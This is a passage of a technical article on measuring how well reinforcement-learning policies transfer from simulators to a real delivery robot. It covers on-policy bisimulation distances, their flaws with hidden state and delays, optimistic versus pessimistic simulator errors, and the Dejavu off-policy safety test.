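The engineer has to recompute the on-policy distance whenever the policy changes. Each computation needs real-world records of the actions the policy takes, which may not exist for a new policy.

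A small on-policy distance for one policy does not show that the next policy will transfer well. For example, in simulator 3 with its action labels swapped, a policy might choose between the two commands at A with equal probability. The robot then takes each route half the time in both models, so the on-policy distance is 0 and the return is 7.425 in both. If training continues in this simulator, the policy settles on the "fast" command and, as before, loses 0.45 on the real robot.

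*MICo* introduces a version of the on-policy distance that takes less computation. It draws a next state from each model independently and averages the distance between them, instead of finding an optimal transport plan. This removes the linear programs, and an engineer can estimate the distance from pairs of logged transitions. It is still an upper bound on the difference between a policy's values, but a state can be at a nonzero distance from itself. In the paper's example, state x gives a reward of 1 and then leads to itself or to state y with equal probability, while y always gives a reward of 0 and never leads back to x. The distance from x to itself is about 1.06.

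This is a serious flaw when comparing simulators. If the real fast route is compared with a perfect copy, independent draws put one robot at G and the other at B in 32 per cent of cases, so the distance is 0.9 × 0.32 × 10 = 2.88. Simulator 1, which never fails, has a distance of 1.8, so the measure ranks it above the perfect copy.

*MICo* also defines a reduced distance, which subtracts half of each state's distance to itself. A perfect copy then scores 0, but the result is no longer an upper limit on the difference in values. In the two-state example, the reduced distance between x and y is 1.29, although their values differ by 1.8. For simulator 1, the same correction gives 1.8 − 1.44 = 0.36, a fifth of the true performance gap. On random MDPs, the reduced distance exceeded the difference in values on average, but that doesn't guarantee an upper limit.

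Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, object to the on-policy distance for a different reason, which is that it averages rewards over the policy's actions before comparing them. In their example, the policy gets a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability in both s₁ and s₂, but through different actions. In a third state, the reward is always ½. The on-policy distance between any two of these states is 0.

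A distance of 0 is correct for predicting average return, since all three states have the same value. It misleads an engineer who cares about the spread of outcomes or which action earns the reward. Zhang and colleagues compare the rewards of every pair of actions before averaging. With the rewards as they state them, the distance between s₁ and s₂ is 4/((2−γ)(4−γ)), or 1.17 at γ = 0.9. Their paper gives half that figure because its calculation uses ½ for a reward of 1. But the new formula also puts s₁ at a distance of 1.17 from itself, so a perfect simulator would again get a nonzero distance. They designed the change for training image encoders, where it raised the average score of two existing methods on all nine simulated control tasks, with three training runs each. They didn't test whether it predicts transfer.

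### When the real system has a memory

The errors described so far make the distance too large or apply it to the wrong policy. A distance that is too small is more dangerous. This can happen when the log has gaps, or when the real system is not an MDP in the simulator's states because what happens next depends on something the state leaves out.

Suppose a failed attempt at the ramp no longer breaks the robot, which slides back to A and can try again. The ramp is dry on half of all days, when every attempt succeeds, and wet on the other half, when every attempt fails. The engineer logs one attempt each morning and finds that it succeeds half the time, so the simulator gives every attempt a 50 per cent chance. The estimated distance and the bound on regret are both 0.

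In the simulator, retrying until the robot gets through is worth 0.9 × 5 / (1 − 0.45) = 8.18, which beats the slow route's 7.65. In reality, the robot earns 9 on dry days, but on wet days it keeps trying and earns nothing. Its average is 4.5, which is 3.15 less than it would earn by always going slow. The theorem still holds because the simulator matches the log, but the log omits the weather.

An engineer can test for this by splitting the records by what happened just before each attempt. In an MDP, the chance of success at A is the same after a failure as on a first attempt. If ten second attempts all fail, the 50 per cent simulator would have produced that result about one time in a thousand. The test requires logs that contain second attempts, and the morning log has none.

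Adding the missing information to the state fixes this. If the robot has a separate state for "at A after a failed attempt", the real success rate there is 0, while the simulated one is still 50 per cent. The distance rises to 8.18 for that state and to 3.68 for the original A. A robot that remembers its failure can also try the ramp once and then go slow, which averages 7.94, better than any policy considered so far.

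Delays cause the same problem. A robot's motors may carry out each command one step late. If the log contains long stretches of the same command, the previous command nearly always equals the current one, and the recorded transitions match those of a simulator without delay. A balancing policy that switches direction often would push the wrong way after every switch. Splitting the records by the previous command reveals the delay, and adding recent commands to the state accounts for it. With four possible commands and a delay of three steps, each original state becomes 64 states, and the log has to cover all of them.

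Researchers who work with camera images often treat a stack of recent frames as the full state, as Zhang and colleagues do. A stack can show speed and sometimes a delay, but it can't show that a dry-looking ramp is slippery before the robot touches it. The on-policy distance doesn't solve this problem, because it also relies on the state being complete.

### Optimistic and pessimistic errors

A distance has no sign, but the harm a simulator does depends on the direction of its errors. Write π for the policy from the simulator and π* for the best real policy. The regret is exactly the sum of three terms:

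- how much the simulator undervalues π*
- how far π* is ahead of π in the simulator
- how much the simulator overvalues π

The middle term is never larger than the training shortfall, because no policy does better in the simulator than the simulator's best one. A well-trained policy can therefore have regret because the simulator overestimates it or because the simulator underestimates a better policy that training passed over.

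| | Undervalues π* by | Simulated lead of π* over π | Overvalues π by | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator 1 | 0 | −1.35 | 1.8 | 0.45 |
| Simulator 2 | −3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Breakdown rate 40% in simulation, 10% in reality | 2.7 | −2.25 | 0 | 0.45 |

The simulators in the first and last rows lose the same amount, but, as we saw with the logs, only an optimistic error like simulator 1's shows up in operation.

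The direction also determines how much real data a safety check needs. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) studies a robot or other system that already runs a safe baseline policy and might replace it with a candidate policy from a simulator. Each step can incur a safety cost, and the expected total must stay below a limit. The paper's method, Dejavu, tests the candidate without running it. It reweights each logged run of the baseline by how much more or less likely the candidate would have been to choose the same actions. It then computes an upper confidence bound on the candidate's cost and promotes the candidate once this bound is below the limit.

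The test is valid however bad the simulator is, but the simulator's quality can change the number of real runs needed. That number depends on the slack, which is the difference between the allowed cost and the candidate's true cost. Tangri and Calliess show that a gap between simulator and reality reduces the slack only if the simulator is optimistic.

Suppose the limit is a 25 per cent chance of breaking down. An optimistic simulator predicts 10 per cent for a policy whose true rate is 20 per cent, so the slack below the limit is 5 points instead of 15. The number of test runs needed grows roughly with 1 + σ²/s², where s is the slack and σ² is the variance of the cost. Ignoring the extra variance from reweighting, this quantity is 65 instead of 5, so the test needs about 13 times as much data. If a pessimistic simulator had predicted 24 per cent, the slack would be larger and the test would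 finish sooner than expected. But if it had predicted 26 per cent, training would have rejected the policy before anyone tested it, even though the true rate is within the limit.

Reweighting needs a baseline that sometimes does what the candidate would do. A baseline that always goes slow provides no evidence about the fast route. If it goes fast in one run out of ten, each of those runs counts ten times for a candidate that always goes fast. Dejavu caps the weights to keep the calculation stable, but a cap that is too low makes a dangerous policy look safer than it is. With a cap of 5, the estimated breakdown rate would be 10 per cent instead of 20. The problem shows in the average weight, which should be 1 but here is 0.5.

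Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated tasks, with 20 training runs each, and allowed it a 10 per cent chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy. Each task paired a deliberately optimistic simulator with a second simulation that stood in for the real system. Dejavu stayed within the 10 per cent limit on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other methods that stayed safe. An algorithm trained directly in the target environment earned the most reward but often exceeded the cost limit.

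The same test can certify a minimum return. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the engineer defines the cost of a step as 1 minus its reward, a discounted cost of at most 2.35 means a return of at least 7.65 at γ = 0.9. Reweighting uses only the two policies' action probabilities, so it also works on the ramp with hidden weather, provided each logged run covers a whole day. But it assumes that runs are independent and that the real system doesn't change, which Tangri and Calliess name as a limitation for systems that operate continuously.

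### From the number to a decision

Before relying on the distance, the engineer splits the log by previous outcome and previous command to see whether the states are sufficient, removes any constant offset from the simulated rewards, and finds which state and action set the maximum. The right measure then depends on what the number will be used for.

| Purpose | Measure | Result for simulator 1 |
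|---|---|---|
| Guarantee a maximum regret | Distance at the starting state, plus training shortfall, plus on-policy distance | 3.6 |
| Shortlist simulators before training | Worst-case distance after removing the offset | 1.8, behind simulators 2 and 3 at 0 |
| Predict one policy's real return | Simulated return, plus or minus the on-policy distance | 9 ± 1.8 |

For a guarantee, the engineer should use the upper end of the estimation error for each distance. If the total exceeds the most that any policy can lose, or if nobody can measure the training shortfall, there is no guarantee, and the engineer needs a test on real runs, such as Dejavu, instead.

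A ranking of simulators is weaker evidence, since a pessimistic simulator can be far from reality and still produce the right policy. Keeping the closest few simulators is safer than trusting only the closest one. The engineer trains a policy in each and compares their actions. If the policies choose the same actions in the states the robot is likely to visit, as those from simulators 2 and 3 do, the choice between those simulators doesn't matter.

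A few paired trials like those Badithela and colleagues use, with the robot and its simulated copy in the same scene, are worth running where the policies disagree. They also help if the range for the policy's return includes the return of an alternative, because a result could then change the decision. If every value in the range leads to the same choice, the trials can only confirm it.

The engineer needs to know whether the fast route breaks the delivery robot less than 15 per cent of the time. Nineteen runs without a breakdown would establish this at 95 per cent confidence. At the true rate of 20 per cent, the robot would pass this test by luck about 1.4 per cent of the time. If the engineer decides before starting to allow one breakdown, the test takes 30 runs. Refuting simulator 1 takes fewer runs. It gives breakdowns a probability of 0, so a single breakdown disproves it, and 14 runs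 have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one. When a breakdown would destroy the robot or hurt someone, the engineer cannot run these trials and needs evidence from a safe baseline instead.

Some findings should stop a deployment even if the distance is small:

- The outcome of an action depends on earlier events that the state doesn't record.
- The policy relies on an action that the log hardly covers, or the estimate left out some of that action's outcomes.
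- An action that succeeds in simulation can leave the real robot where it started, and the policy has no rule for giving up.
- The lower end of the policy's predicted return is below the return of a policy that already works.
- A paired trial ends in a way that the simulator treats as impossible.

In the last case, the engineer should add the missing outcome to the simulator, train a new policy, and compute its distance, rather than run more trials of the old policy.
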